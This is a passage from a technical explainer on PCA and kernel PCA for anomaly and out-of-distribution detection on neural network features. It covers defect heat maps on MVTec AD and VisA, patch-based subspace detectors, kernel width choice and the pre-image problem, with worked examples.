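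The choice of network made a much larger difference than the 0.7 points between FRE and PatchCore on MVTec AD. With VGG16, an older convolutional network, FRE's average AUROC was only 91.1%.

### Turning the error into a heat map

An inspector also needs to know where the defect is. To show this, Ndiour and colleagues put the error vector $e = z - \hat z$ back into the shape of the layer's output, with $C$ channels on a grid, and average the channels at each grid cell $(i,j)$:

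$$M(i,j) = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C} e(c,i,j)$$

The method then enlarges this map to the size of the photograph. The formula averages signed errors, so an error of 3 in one channel would cancel an error of −3 in another. Averaging absolute or squared errors would avoid this.

They evaluated the maps by pixel-wise AUROC, which treats every pixel as a separate input, and by PRO (per-region overlap). PRO measures how much of each defective region the detector marks and weights all regions equally, so a small scratch counts as much as a large stain. For ResNet50, a deeper relative of ResNet-18, the results on MVTec AD depended heavily on the layer. The grid sizes below are for the 256 × 256 images used in the experiment.

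| ResNet50 layer | Grid | PRO | Pixel-wise AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (nearest the input) | 64 × 64 | 85.5% | 94.7% |
| 2 | 32 × 32 | 92.5% | 97.8% |
| 3 | 16 × 16 | 91.3% | 97.4% |
| 4 (nearest the output) | 8 × 8 | 71.3% | 93.2% |

Ndiour and colleagues attribute the advantage of the middle layers to a balance between layers near the input, which preserve position well, and layers near the output, which hold more information about what the image contains. The last layer's grid is also too coarse to outline a thin scratch, since each cell covers 32 × 32 pixels. Pixel-wise AUROC hides much of this problem because large defects contribute most of the defective pixels.

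Combining three neighboring layers improved the maps further. Ndiour and colleagues took the geometric mean at each pixel:

$$M_{3L} = (M_{m-1}\cdot M_m\cdot M_{m+1})^{1/3}$$

Here $m$ is the middle layer. A geometric mean favors locations where all the layers have a high error. Errors of 8, 1 and 1 have an average of 3.3 but a geometric mean of 2, whereas errors of 8, 8 and 8 give 8 under both. With ResNet50, overall PRO rose from 92.5% to 93.9%, slightly above PatchCore's 93.4%. However, PRO for cables fell from 90.2% to 89.1%.

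### Speed on a CPU

Ndiour and colleagues timed the method on an Intel Xeon Platinum 8280 server processor, without a graphics card. The image rate covers loading and resizing the photograph, running the network and computing the score. The fitting time is for the PCA of one MVTec AD category at one layer.

| Network | Image-level AUROC | PRO, one layer | PRO, three layers | Images per second | Fitting time |
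|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 91.1% | 90.9% | 91.0% | 133.1 | 8.75 s |
| ResNet18 | 94.1% | 90.5% | 92.7% | 251.5 | 5.77 s |
| ResNet50 | 94.2% | 92.5% | 93.9% | 89.2 | 11.25 s |
| EfficientNet-B5 | 98.4% | 88.7% | 91.4% | 61.5 | 7.35 s |

Industrial cameras typically take 30 images per second, so one such processor could handle two cameras with EfficientNet-B5 or eight with ResNet18. EfficientNet-B5 recognized defective items best, but it was the slowest network and its single-layer maps had the lowest PRO scores.

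### Why position matters

Flattening preserves position, so it works well when every item appears in the same place, as many do in MVTec AD. *Deep Learning for Unsupervised Anomaly Localization in Industrial Images* (2022) criticizes the dataset for overly consistent lighting, aligned items in some categories, and few functional defects. FRE may do worse on a production line where items arrive at varying positions and angles.

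Flattening also makes it hard to learn from only a few photographs. The second layer of ResNet50 produces 512 × 32 × 32 = 524,288 numbers per photograph, but by Turk and Pentland's limit, even 391 training images span at most 390 directions in that space.

### Fitting PCA to patches

Newer detectors instead treat every patch of a photograph as a separate data point. SubspaceAD, from Lendering and colleagues, uses DINOv2, a vision transformer pretrained without labels. The largest version of DINOv2 computes 1,536 numbers for each patch of 14 × 14 pixels. A photograph resized to 672 × 672 pixels has 2,304 patches, and SubspaceAD adds 30 rotated copies, so each photograph provides 71,424 vectors for the fit. SubspaceAD fits one subspace to all patches of a product. The squared FRE of each patch gives the heat map directly. The score for the whole image is the mean of the highest 1% of patch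 errors, because an average over all patches would dilute a small defect.

With one defect-free photograph per category, SubspaceAD reached an image-level AUROC of 97.1% on MVTec AD and 93.2% on VisA, a more varied set with 12 categories. With all the training photographs, it reached 99.2% on MVTec AD and 98.2% on VisA. AnomalyDINO, which compares DINOv2 patches with their nearest stored neighbors, reached 99.5% and 97.6%.

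The middle layers again worked best. With four photographs per category, averaging layers 22–28 of the 40 gave an AUROC of 94.1% on VisA, compared with 89.3% for the last layer alone. Lendering and colleagues say this is because the deepest layers tend to replace local detail with information about the object's category.

SubspaceAD can work without a set of known good items. Lendering and colleagues fitted the subspace to the entire unlabeled test set of each category, including defective items, and still reached 96.6% on MVTec AD and 94.1% on VisA. This works if defects are rare and differ from one another, because such defects have little influence on the leading components.

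However, the score does not detect any kind of variation that is present in the fitting data. In the transistor category, a wrongly rotated part counts as a defect, so Lendering and colleagues normally leave out the rotated copies there. When they included them, AUROC with one photograph fell from 96.6% to 89.1%.

Patch methods also lose information about where things belong. If a transistor is missing, the exposed circuit board can pass as normal because similar board appears elsewhere in good photographs. SubspaceAD had a PRO of only 68.9% on transistors with one training photograph and 72.7% with four. In the 2022 tests, which used all the training images, single-layer FRE scored 92.9% on transistors and the patch-based PatchCore 83.7%, probably because FRE's flattened features keep the position of each patch.

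SubspaceAD, the newer method, is also slower. It takes about 300 milliseconds per photograph on an Nvidia H100, a data-center graphics processor, and running the network takes about 226 of those. Smaller versions of DINOv2 are faster but less accurate.

### One subspace or many

A single product can contain several kinds of surface. On a circuit board, for example, the printing on the chips may vary between boards while the bare surface stays the same. A single subspace for both surfaces has to include the directions in which the printing varies, so a defect that shifts the features of a bare patch along those directions gets a low error.

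*One Subspace Is Not Enough* (Pröll and Hegenbart, 2026) addresses this with LocalSubspaceAD, which groups similar patches into up to 128 clusters, fits PCA to each cluster, and scores a new patch by its smallest error over all the subspaces. A single subspace needed about 940 of the 1,536 dimensions to keep 99% of the variance, while the median local subspace needed about 312. The local version can therefore detect deviations in many more directions.

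The comparison used four defect-free photographs per category and included Real-IAD, another industrial dataset, on which AUROC is lower. The competing methods below are DuoAD, a nearest-neighbor method that reweights its scores using the vision model's summary of the whole image, and UniVAD, which compares patches only within the same component of an object.

| Image-level AUROC, four photographs | MVTec AD | VisA | Real-IAD |
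|---|---|---|---|
| SubspaceAD | 97.66% | 94.79% | 91.65% |
| LocalSubspaceAD | 98.58% | 96.21% | 93.03% |
| DuoAD | 98.01% | 93.82% | 91.17% |
| UniVAD | 97.99% | 95.75% | not tested |

LocalSubspaceAD's leads over UniVAD are small relative to how much the results varied with the choice of photographs. Its gains over SubspaceAD are more consistent but depend on the product. On VisA, averaged over the one-, two- and four-photograph settings, it gained 2.78 points over SubspaceAD on circuit boards and lost 0.69 on images of single objects.

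Adding subspaces can also make detection worse. With only two clusters, average AUROC on VisA fell from 94.09% to 91.76%, partly because the larger subspace could reconstruct almost any patch, which the smallest-error rule then accepted. Assigning patches to clusters at random still improved AUROC by about 0.75 points, so some of the benefit comes from having more subspaces rather than from matching them to surfaces.

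### Current rankings

Whether PCA beats nearest-neighbor search seems to depend on the vision model. In *Beyond Isolated Patch Matching*, Zhu (2026) ran SubspaceAD and AnomalyDINO on medium-sized versions of DINOv2, with 1 to 16 photographs per category. AnomalyDINO had the higher image-level AUROC in every comparison on MVTec AD and VisA, while SubspaceAD always had the higher PRO. With 16 photographs on VisA, AUROC was 95.7% for AnomalyDINO and 93.5% for SubspaceAD. But when Pröll and Hegenbart ran PatchCore on features from the largest DINOv2, its AUROC on VisA was 0.39 to 1.58 points below SubspaceAD's.

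Zhu's own detector combines the two approaches. To reduce the influence of ordinary variation, it halves each patch's deviation from the mean along the 64 leading principal directions, then searches for nearest neighbors. Removing those directions completely, as a reconstruction error does, lowered PRO on MVTec AD from 94.4% to 93.6%, so position within the principal subspace carried some useful information.

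Roming, Lehnerer and colleagues (2026), in *SuperADD*, describe MVTec AD as largely saturated, meaning that it no longer separates the best methods well. They use its successor, MVTec AD 2, which has eight categories, including rice, transparent vials and reflective cans, photographed under varying lighting. They report the pixel-level F1 score, which combines the share of marked pixels that are defective with the share of defective pixels that the detector marks. Unlike AUROC, it requires a fixed threshold. On the hidden test set, PatchCore scored 3.7% and SuperADD, a nearest-neighbor method with a newer vision model, scored 57.4%. The best of the other methods, which trains a network to reconstruct normal content, scored 53.8%. The comparison includes no PCA-based detector, so it does not show how one would rank on MVTec AD 2.

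Setting a threshold is a problem for PCA detectors too. In *How Many Categories Are Enough?*, Thai and Nguyen (2026) scored each of four defect-free photographs with a subspace fitted to the other three, and raised an alarm when a new item's error exceeded all four scores. If a good item is equally likely to rank anywhere among the five, it causes a false alarm 20% of the time. On MVTec AD images with added noise, the actual rate was 34.1%. Even without noise, four photographs can't support a false-alarm target below 20%, and a 5% target needs at least 19 photographs.

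## Kernel PCA and the problem of mapping back

The linear score assumes that familiar features lie near a flat subspace. At two of the three ResNet-18 layers described earlier, that subspace needed at least 90% of the dimensions. Ndiour and colleagues suspected that features away from the penultimate layer can be far from normally distributed, so that their covariance matrix misses part of their structure. For such layers they used kernel PCA, which runs ordinary PCA after a nonlinear mapping. They chose it because it extends PCA directly, which makes the linear and nonlinear scores easy to compare, and because it takes less computation than other methods of fitting curved surfaces.

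### Training features on a circle

Suppose a layer produces two numbers, and the training features are spread uniformly around a circle of radius 1 centered at the origin. Two anomalies, (0, 0) and (2, 0), each lie 1 unit from the nearest training feature.

Linear PCA fails on this data however many components it keeps. With two components, the subspace is the whole plane and every feature has an error of zero. With one, the choice of direction is arbitrary because every direction has a variance of 0.5. If the software keeps the first axis, the error is the absolute value of the second coordinate. Both anomalies, (2, 0) and the origin, then score 0, while the familiar feature (0, 1) scores 1. Another direction would give (2, 0) some error, but the origin would still score 0 because it is the mean of the data.

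Other linear methods have the same trouble with ring-shaped data. In *Kernel Outlier Detection*, Dağıdır, Hubert and Rousseeuw (2025) placed 800 regular points around a circle, 100 outliers in a cluster inside it and 100 more near a larger circle. They scored each point by its most extreme deviation along any straight line through the data. By this measure, the inner cluster was much less unusual than the regular points.

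The circle does have a simple equation in terms of squares. If a feature has coordinates $(s,t)$, it lies on the circle when $s^2+t^2=1$. This suggests mapping each feature to a vector of squares and products:

$$\Phi(s,t) = (s^2,\; \sqrt2\,st,\; t^2)$$

In this three-dimensional mapped space, the training features all lie on the plane where the first and third coordinates add up to 1, and no feature off the circle maps to that plane. Ordinary PCA in this space can therefore find a flat subspace that describes the circle exactly.

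### The kernel trick

Listing squares and products is easy for two numbers but not for hundreds. *Nonlinear Component Analysis as a Kernel Eigenvalue Problem* (Schölkopf, Smola and Müller, 1998) gives the example of 16 × 16 pixel images, for which the products of five pixel values form a space with about $10^{10}$ dimensions, too many to compute with directly.

PCA does not need those coordinates, however. It can work from the inner products between data points alone, and for many mappings a short formula gives the inner product of two mapped points. For the mapping above, the formula is

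$$\Phi(z)\cdot\Phi(z') = (z\cdot z')^2 = k(z,z')$$

For example, (1, 0) and (2, 0) map to (1, 0, 0) and (4, 0, 0), whose inner product is 4. The kernel $k$ gives the same value from the original vectors, since $(1\cdot 2+0\cdot 0)^2=4$. Replacing every inner product in a method with a kernel is called the kernel trick. Raising the inner product to the fifth power instead of squaring it gives the inner product in the space of all five-pixel products, with almost no extra computation.

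Not every function of two vectors is an inner product in some space. The requirement is that, for any set of points, the matrix of kernel values has no negative eigenvalues. The most widely used kernel that meets it is the Gaussian, also called the radial basis function or RBF kernel:

$$k(z,z') = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert z-z'\rVert^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

The kernel's value is 1 when two feature vectors are identical and falls toward 0 as the distance between them grows, at a rate set by the width $\sigma$. The kernel corresponds to a mapping into a space with infinitely many dimensions, so the only way to compute exactly in that space is through the kernel.

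### From the kernel matrix to principal components

Schölkopf and colleagues derived kernel PCA by rewriting PCA so that the mapped points appear only in inner products. The procedure starts from the $N \times N$ kernel matrix $K$, whose entries are $K_{ij}=k(z_i,z_j)$ for the training features $z_1,\dots,z_N$.

PCA also needs centered data, but the mean of the mapped points may have infinitely many coordinates. Centering the matrix has the same effect. From each entry, subtract the mean of its row and the mean of its column, then add the mean of the whole matrix:

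$$\tilde K_{ij} = K_{ij} - \frac1N\sum_r K_{ir} - \frac1N\sum_r K_{rj} + \frac1{N^2}\sum_{r,s}K_{rs}$$

The entries of $\tilde K$ are the inner products of the centered mapped points $\tilde\Phi(z_i)$.

Every principal direction $V$ with nonzero variance is a weighted sum of those centered points. This holds because multiplying $V$ by the covariance matrix produces such a sum, and for an eigenvector the result is a multiple of $V$. So

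$$V = \sum_{i=1}^N a_i\,\tilde\Phi(z_i)$$

Finding $V$ thus reduces to finding $N$ weights. Putting this sum into the eigenvector equation and taking inner products with each training point leads to

$$\tilde K a = N\lambda\, a$$

where $\lambda$ is the variance along $V$. The weights form an eigenvector of the centered kernel matrix. To give $V$ length one, the weights must satisfy $N\lambda\,(a\cdot a)=1$.

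The coordinate of a new feature $z$ along the $l$-th direction is then

$$y_l(z) = \sum_{i=1}^N a_i^{(l)}\,\tilde k(z,z_i)$$

where $\tilde k$ is the kernel centered in the same way, using the means from the training set. With the linear kernel $k(z,z')=z\cdot z'$, the whole procedure gives ordinary PCA. It is then the same shortcut that Turk and Pentland used for photographs.

Four training features are enough to reproduce the circle example. Place them at 0°, 45°, 90° and 135°. Under the squared kernel, they have the same mean and covariance in the mapped space as the full circle. The kernel matrix and its centered version are

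$$K=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.5&0&0.5\\0.5&1&0.5&0\\0&0.5&1&0.5\\0.5&0&0.5&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad \tilde K=\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0&-0.5&0\\0&0.5&0&-0.5\\-0.5&0&0.5&0\\0&-0.5&0&0.5\end{pmatrix}$$

The centered matrix has two eigenvalues of 1 and two of 0. Dividing by $N=4$ gives a variance of 0.25 along each of two components, which together account for all the variance. Their weights are $(1,0,-1,0)/\sqrt2$ and $(0,1,0,-1)/\sqrt2$.

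Linear PCA can find at most as many directions as the layer has dimensions, whereas kernel PCA can find up to $N-1$ after centering. Detection is possible in the circle example because the mapped space has a third dimension. The two kept components span a plane, and an unusual feature can stand out in the remaining direction.

### Measuring the error in the mapped space

*Kernel PCA for novelty detection* takes the squared distance from a mapped feature to the principal subspace as its measure of novelty. Hoffmann had derived the score two years earlier in a doctoral thesis. *Cylindrical potential* (Hoffmann, 2005), the relevant section, starts from the same application of Pythagoras' theorem that holds for linear PCA. The squared error is the squared distance from the mean minus the squared coordinates along the $q$ kept components:

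$$E(z)^2 = \tilde k(z,z) - \sum_{l=1}^{q} y_l(z)^2$$

The first term is also available from the kernel:

$$\tilde k(z,z) = k(z,z) - \frac2N\sum_{i}k(z,z_i) + \frac1{N^2}\sum_{i,j}k(z_i,z_j)$$

Nothing in these formulas requires a point in the layer's own space, so this kernel-space error needs no pre-image.

For the anomaly (2, 0), the squared kernel gives $k(z,z)=16$. Its kernel values with the four training features are 4, 2, 0 and 2, with a mean of 2, and the mean of the whole kernel matrix is 0.5. The squared distance from the mean is therefore 16 − 2 × 2 + 0.5 = 12.5. Centering the four kernel values gives 2, 0, −2 and 0, so the coordinates along the two components are 2.83 and 0. Their squares sum to 8, so the squared error is 12.5 − 8 = 4.5 and the error is 2.12.

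For a feature at any distance $r$ from the origin, the same steps give

$$E(z) = \frac{|r^2-1|}{\sqrt2}$$

The error is 0 everywhere on the circle, 0.71 at the origin and 2.12 at (2, 0). The detector now flags both anomalies. It scores the outer one three times as high, although both are equally far from the training data, because squaring the coordinates stretches the space outside the circle and compresses the space inside it.

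Without subtracting the squared coordinates, the detector could not distinguish the inner anomaly from the training data. If it kept no components, the squared score would be $r^4-r^2+0.5$, which equals 0.5 both on the circle and at the origin.

With a Gaussian kernel and no components kept, the score is higher where the estimated density of the training features is lower. The term $k(z,z)$ is always 1 and the last term does not depend on $z$, so only the average kernel value between $z$ and the training features affects the ranking. Hoffmann (2005) points out that this average is proportional to the Parzen window estimate, a density estimate formed by placing a small bump on each training point and adding up the bumps.

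Hoffmann tested how much the components add in *Spherical compared to cylindrical potential*, another section of the thesis. For each score, Hoffmann drew the boundary that enclosed the same area as the shape and counted the training points inside. On a shape made of a ring, a line and a square, the boundary covered 68.2% of the points with no components and 93.7% with 40. On a vortex, coverage rose from 25.6% to 95.0%. These results show that the score can follow a complicated outline, but they don't show how it performs on deep features, because the shapes have only two dimensions and the counts come from training points.

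Two other kernel detectors, the one-class support vector machine and support vector data description, also draw a boundary in the mapped space. The second finds the smallest sphere that encloses the mapped training points. According to lecture slides by Boley, *Fisher Discriminant Analysis with Kernels*, the two give the same result with a Gaussian kernel. The sphere has the same radius in every direction, whereas the kernel-space error increases only with variation orthogonal to the principal components.

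### How the Gaussian kernel changes the score

Linear reconstruction error misses features that move far from the training data but stay in the fitted subspace, such as (30, 1, 0.1) in the earlier example. A Gaussian kernel makes these features detectable. As a feature moves away from all the training data in any direction, its kernel values with the training data fall toward zero, so the kept components can no longer represent it.

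Tan, Ottewill and Thornhill (2020), in *Monitoring Statistics and Tuning of Kernel Principal Component Analysis*, demonstrated this with two process variables that normally rise together. They tested three faults: one that kept the relationship but exceeded the normal range, one that broke the relationship within the range, and one that did both. The kernel-space error detected all three on its own, whereas linear PCA needed both the residual and Hotelling's $T^2$.

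The same analysis found that $T^2$ becomes unreliable with a Gaussian kernel. It is small near the center of the training data, rises with distance, and then falls again far away because all the kernel values approach zero there. An upper limit on $T^2$ missed all three faults. Moghaddam and Pentland's advice to combine the residual with position inside the subspace therefore does not apply directly to Gaussian kernels.

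The kernel-space error levels off at a finite value far from the data. On the circle, with $\sigma^2=2$ and two components, it is 0.34 for the training features, 0.50 at the origin and 0.96 at (2, 0), and it can never exceed 1.21. This limit does little harm to detection, because very distant features still score higher than familiar ones, but large and enormous deviations get nearly the same score.

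The error on the circle itself is no longer zero because a Gaussian kernel spreads the variance over more than two components. Keeping more components would reduce the error. Tan and colleagues kept enough components to explain 99% of the variance in the mapped space, and the *Discussion* in Hoffmann's thesis suggests that extracting more is useless beyond that point.

Kernel methods also need much more memory and computation than linear PCA. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, the kernel matrix has 2.5 billion entries, or about 10 gigabytes at four bytes each. Fitting each class separately reduces this to ten matrices with 25 million entries each. Scoring a new feature requires computing its kernel value with every training feature in the fit. Detectors for larger datasets avoid this by approximating the kernel.

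### Choosing the kernel width

The width $\sigma$ determines which features a Gaussian kernel treats as similar. For two features 1 unit apart, the kernel value is 0.99 with $\sigma=10$, 0.37 with $\sigma=1$ and practically zero with $\sigma=0.1$. Kernel PCA loses its advantage when $\sigma$ is very large or very small.

If the kernel is very wide compared with the distances between features, the exponential is nearly a straight line:

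$$k(z,z') \approx 1-\frac{\lVert z\rVert^2+\lVert z'\rVert^2-2\,z\cdot z'}{\sigma^2}$$

Centering removes the 1 and the two squared lengths, which are each constant along a row or column of the kernel matrix, and leaves only the inner product. Tan and colleagues show that the centered kernel matrix becomes $2/\sigma^2$ times that of linear PCA. The two matrices have the same eigenvectors, so the method approaches ordinary PCA and can no longer fit curved structure in the data.

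If the kernel is very narrow, every pair of distinct features has a kernel value near zero, so their mapped points are nearly orthogonal and the kernel matrix approaches the identity. After centering, $N-1$ eigenvalues equal 1, so the data has the same variance along all the corresponding directions. A new feature that does not coincide with a training feature has zero coordinates along these directions, and its squared error is $1+1/N$ wherever it lies. A new in-distribution input and an OOD input therefore get the same score, and AUROC falls to 50%.

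Tan and colleagues tested widths between these extremes on points scattered around a parabola. They set the alarm threshold to flag about 1% of normal points. With $\sigma^2=1.5$, the detector missed none of 394 anomalies, and its false-alarm rate on 500 new normal points was close to the intended 1%. With $\sigma^2=0.2$, it also missed none but raised many false alarms. At values above 1.5, it missed more and more anomalies.

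A very wide kernel can also have a low false-alarm rate on familiar data, so a low rate alone does not justify a width. Tan and colleagues set an upper limit of $\sqrt2$ times the largest distance between two training features, then choose the smallest width below it that gives an acceptable false-alarm rate.

Other rules need no validation data but give different widths. Hoffmann recommends a width between 10% and 50% of the square root of the total variance. Dağıdır and colleagues set $\sigma^2$ to the median squared distance between pairs of points. For the circle, the first rule gives a width between 0.1 and 0.5, and the second gives 1.41. Some papers write the Gaussian kernel with $2\sigma^2$ in place of $\sigma^2$, which changes the width quoted for the same kernel by a factor of 1.41, but this is too small to explain the gap. In their 2020 experiments, Ndiour and colleagues instead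 tuned the width on Tiny ImageNet, their stand-in OOD data.

### When the reconstruction has no pre-image

The feature reconstruction error of Ndiour and colleagues is a distance in the layer's own space, for both the linear and the kernel version. It requires a feature $\hat z$ whose mapped point equals the reconstruction

$$P(z) = \bar\Phi + \sum_{l=1}^{q} y_l(z)\,V_l$$

where $\bar\Phi$ is the mean of the mapped training features. With linear PCA, the only difficulty was choosing among many pre-images. With kernel PCA, there may be none at all.

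In the circle example, the origin has coordinate zero along both kept components, so its reconstruction is the mean (1/2, 0, 1/2). This point has no exact pre-image $(s,t)$, because $s^2=1/2$ and $t^2=1/2$ would make $st$ equal to 1/2 or −1/2, while the middle coordinate requires it to be 0. The mapped features form a curved surface inside the three-dimensional space, and averaging points on a curved surface usually gives a point off it.

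The usual remedy is to find the feature whose mapped point is closest to the reconstruction. For a feature at distance $r$ from the origin, the squared distance to (1/2, 0, 1/2) is $r^4-r^2+1/2$. This is smallest at $r=0.71$ and does not depend on the angle, so every point at that radius is an equally good approximation. The pre-image error of the origin is therefore 0.71 whichever point the detector uses.

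The other anomaly, (2, 0), maps to (4, 0, 0) and has the reconstruction (2.5, 0, −1.5). The third coordinate of a mapped point is a square, so it can't be negative, and again no exact pre-image exists. The closest mapped point belongs to both (1.58, 0) and (−1.58, 0), because the squared kernel maps $z$ and $-z$ to the same point. The pre-image error is 0.42 if we choose the first, which is nearer to the input, and 3.58 if we choose the second.

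| Feature | Distance to circle | Linear error, one component | Linear error, two components | Kernel-space error | Pre-image error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), familiar | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1), familiar | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| (2, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2.12 | 0.42 |

Where two pre-images tie, the last column uses the nearer one. Both kernel scores separate the anomalies from the training data, but they rank the two anomalies in opposite order. A feature outside the circle counts as more unusual than the origin once its radius exceeds 1.41 under the kernel-space error, but only once it exceeds 2.83 under the pre-image error. Switching scores can therefore change a detector's ranking even with the same kernel, training data and fitted components.

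The pre-image error also differs from the distance to the training data, although both have the same units. The approximate pre-images of the two anomalies lie at radii 0.71 and 1.58, off the circle on which the familiar features lie, because minimizing a distance in the mapped space does not force the pre-image onto that circle.

### The fixed-point iteration for Gaussian kernels

For most kernels, finding the closest mapped point is a nonlinear optimization problem. Mika, Schölkopf and colleagues developed a simple procedure for the Gaussian kernel in *Kernel PCA and De-Noising in Feature Spaces* (1999). They wanted to clean up noisy data by projecting it onto the principal components and mapping the result back.

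Exact pre-images are rare with the Gaussian kernel. The mapped point of a feature can be pictured as a Gaussian bump centered on that feature. The reconstruction is a weighted sum of many such bumps, which generally does not have the shape of a single bump.

The reconstruction can be written as a weighted sum of the mapped training features, $P(z)=\sum_i\gamma_i\Phi(z_i)$. The weights follow from the fit and the new feature's coordinates:

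$$\gamma_i = \frac1N+\sum_{l=1}^{q}y_l(z)\,a_i^{(l)}$$

Since $k(\hat z,\hat z)$ is always 1 for a Gaussian kernel, the closest mapped point is the one with the largest inner product with $P(z)$, namely $\sum_i\gamma_i k(\hat z,z_i)$. At a maximum the gradient is zero, which gives an equation with $\hat z$ on both sides. Mika and colleagues solve it by repeated substitution:

$$\hat z_{t+1} = \frac{\sum_i \gamma_i\exp(-\lVert\hat z_t-z_i\rVert^2/\sigma^2)\,z_i}{\sum_i \gamma_i\exp(-\lVert\hat z_t-z_i\rVert^2/\sigma^2)}$$

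Each step replaces the current guess with a weighted average of the training features, in which those closest to the guess get the most weight. The process ends when the guess stops changing.

Some of the weights $\gamma_i$ can be negative, so the denominator can come close to zero and send the next guess far away. Mika and colleagues recommend restarting from another point when this happens. The iteration can also settle on a suboptimal point, so its result depends on where it starts. *KPCA denoising and the pre-image problem revisited* (Teixeira, Tomé and colleagues, 2007) addresses this by solving a system of linear equations to find a good starting point.

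Starting the iteration at the new feature itself, the natural choice for OOD detection, can hide an anomaly. In the circle example with a Gaussian kernel, the origin is equally far from all the training features, so the weights are all equal and the first step returns the average of the training features, which is the origin. The iteration stops there with a pre-image error of zero.

Whether a restart would help depends on the kernel width. With $\sigma^2=0.5$, the origin is a poor solution, and starting slightly to one side of it leads to a pre-image at radius 0.83, which gives the anomaly a large error. With any $\sigma^2$ above 1, the origin is its own best pre-image, so even a perfect optimizer would return an error of zero. The median rule gives $\sigma^2=2$, which is in this range. At that width, the kernel-space error is still higher for the origin (0.50) than for the training features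 (0.34).

Mika and colleagues tested noise removal, but their experiments also bear on how well a pre-image reproduces familiar data. In one, they generated eleven clusters in ten dimensions and compared how close kernel and linear PCA brought each point to the center of its cluster. For tight clusters, with a standard deviation of 0.05, and nine components, the mean squared distance was 92 times smaller with kernel PCA. A single kernel model can thus represent separate clusters that a linear subspace describes poorly. When the standard deviation was 0.8, the distance was only 2.4 times smaller.

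In another experiment, they trained on 3,000 images of handwritten digits with 256 pixels each. When each method used its best number of components, kernel PCA removed Gaussian noise better than linear PCA by a factor of 1.6. But linear PCA reproduced clean digits better once it had more than about ten components. The kernel reconstruction of a three looked like a typical three rather than the one in the image.

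This tendency could help or hurt an OOD detector. An unfamiliar feature that the method pulls toward a typical familiar one gets a large error, as it should. But a familiar feature with unusual details also moves toward the typical one and gets a larger error than linear PCA would give it. The digit experiments did not include OOD inputs, so they don't show which effect is larger.

### Finding the pre-image from distances

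Kwok and Tsang (2004), in *The Pre-Image Problem in Kernel Methods*, replaced the iteration with a direct calculation. Their method finds the pre-image from its distances to several training features, and they compare this to satellite positioning.

The method first computes the distance in the mapped space from the reconstruction $P(z)$ to each training feature. It then converts these to distances in the layer's own space. For a Gaussian kernel, the squared mapped distance between two features is $\tilde d^2 = 2-2\exp(-d^2/\sigma^2)$, where $d$ is their ordinary distance. Solving for $d$ gives

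$$d^2 = -\sigma^2\ln\left(1-\frac{\tilde d^2}{2}\right)$$

Finally, the method takes the nearest training features (ten in the experiments) and finds the point whose distances to them best match the converted distances in the least-squares sense. This takes one singular value decomposition and needs no starting guess that could affect the result.

Kwok and Tsang tested the distance method on handwritten digits with Gaussian noise and with randomly flipped pixels, using either 300 or 60 training images per digit. It removed noise better than the iteration of Mika and colleagues. They also derived a similar iteration for a polynomial kernel. That iteration failed to converge even after repeated restarts, while the distance method produced reasonable images. They used the test images to choose the number of components, so the results may be optimistic.

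The conversion formula is exact only between two mapped features, and the reconstruction usually is not one, so the resulting distances can be inconsistent. For the origin, at the center of the circle, with $\sigma^2=2$, the formula puts the pre-image 0.79 from every training feature, but no point in the plane is within that distance of every point on the circle. The least-squares step returns the one point equally far from the neighbors, which is the origin. The anomaly therefore again has a pre-image error of zero, this time at any kernel width.

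The conversion works for a polynomial kernel only if the power is odd, because an even power loses the sign of the inner product. The method therefore can't handle the squared kernel in the circle example.

Restricting the search to a few neighbors saves time but limits which pre-images it can find. Ten neighbors span at most nine dimensions, so in a 512-dimensional layer the pre-image misses any variation of the new feature outside those nine. This increases the error for OOD features, which helps detection, but it also increases the error for familiar features, which vary in more directions than their ten neighbors cover. The fixed-point iteration has a milder form of this limit because its pre-images are combinations of all the training features.

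Schölkopf and colleagues had also suggested training a regression model to predict the original features from their kernel components. This would give a single answer for each new feature without a search. But the model learns only from familiar features, so its output is unconstrained for coordinates unlike any in the training set.

### When a detector needs a pre-image

Ranking inputs at one layer with one kernel does not require a pre-image. The error in kernel space can be computed exactly once the components are known, without an unstable search or an arbitrary choice among tied solutions. Hoffmann's score is computed this way, including in PyOD, a software library for outlier detection. Fang, Tao and colleagues also measure the error in kernel space in *Kernel PCA for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024), using kernels they designed for the penultimate layer.

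A pre-image is needed to measure the error in the layer's own units. Errors in kernel space depend on the kernel as well as the data. On the circle, the point (2, 0) scores 2.12 with the squared kernel and 0.96 with the Gaussian kernel, and neither number can be compared with a linear FRE. With pre-images, all the errors are distances between features of the same layer, so they can be compared to check how much of a feature a nonlinear fit reproduces that a linear fit does not. However, the circle example shows that an input with a smaller pre-image error is not necessarily more familiar.

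The other reason to map back is to produce heat maps like those the linear detector gives in defect inspection. The kernel-space error is a single number, and the coordinates used to compute it do not correspond to places in the image. With the squared kernel, most of these coordinates are products of two feature entries, which may come from opposite corners of the image. Comparing the feature with its pre-image gives one error value for each entry, and therefore for each grid cell.

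## Tests of linear and kernel scores at different layers

Ndiour and colleagues present kernel PCA as a way to extend the feature reconstruction error (FRE) to any layer of a network. They reason that PCA captures only second-order structure (variances and covariances). This is enough for features near the output, which are roughly Gaussian and so have little other structure. Features at other layers may be far from Gaussian, so a detector there needs a nonlinear model.

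In their own tests, the kernel score usually did better than the linear one at layers far from the output and always did worse at the layer nearest the output, which fits the argument. However, the three largest gains all came from one network, and scores with no nonlinear part gave much of the same improvement.

### Are features Gaussian near the output and curved elsewhere?

PCA uses only the mean and covariance of the features, so it gives the same result for any two datasets that share both. The circle of training features in the kernel PCA example has the same mean and covariance as a round Gaussian cloud, so PCA can't tell the two apart. For Gaussian data, using only the mean and covariance loses no information, because they determine the whole distribution.

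The linear score needs features that lie near a flat surface, whatever their distribution within it. For example, points spread evenly over a flat disc in three dimensions are not Gaussian, but PCA still finds the plane of the disc and gives an error to any point outside that plane.

Lee and colleagues claimed that features are Gaussian near the output. If each class has Gaussian features with the same covariance, the correct class probabilities take the form of a softmax. But a softmax classifier can also work well on features that are not Gaussian, so its working well does not imply that the features are Gaussian.

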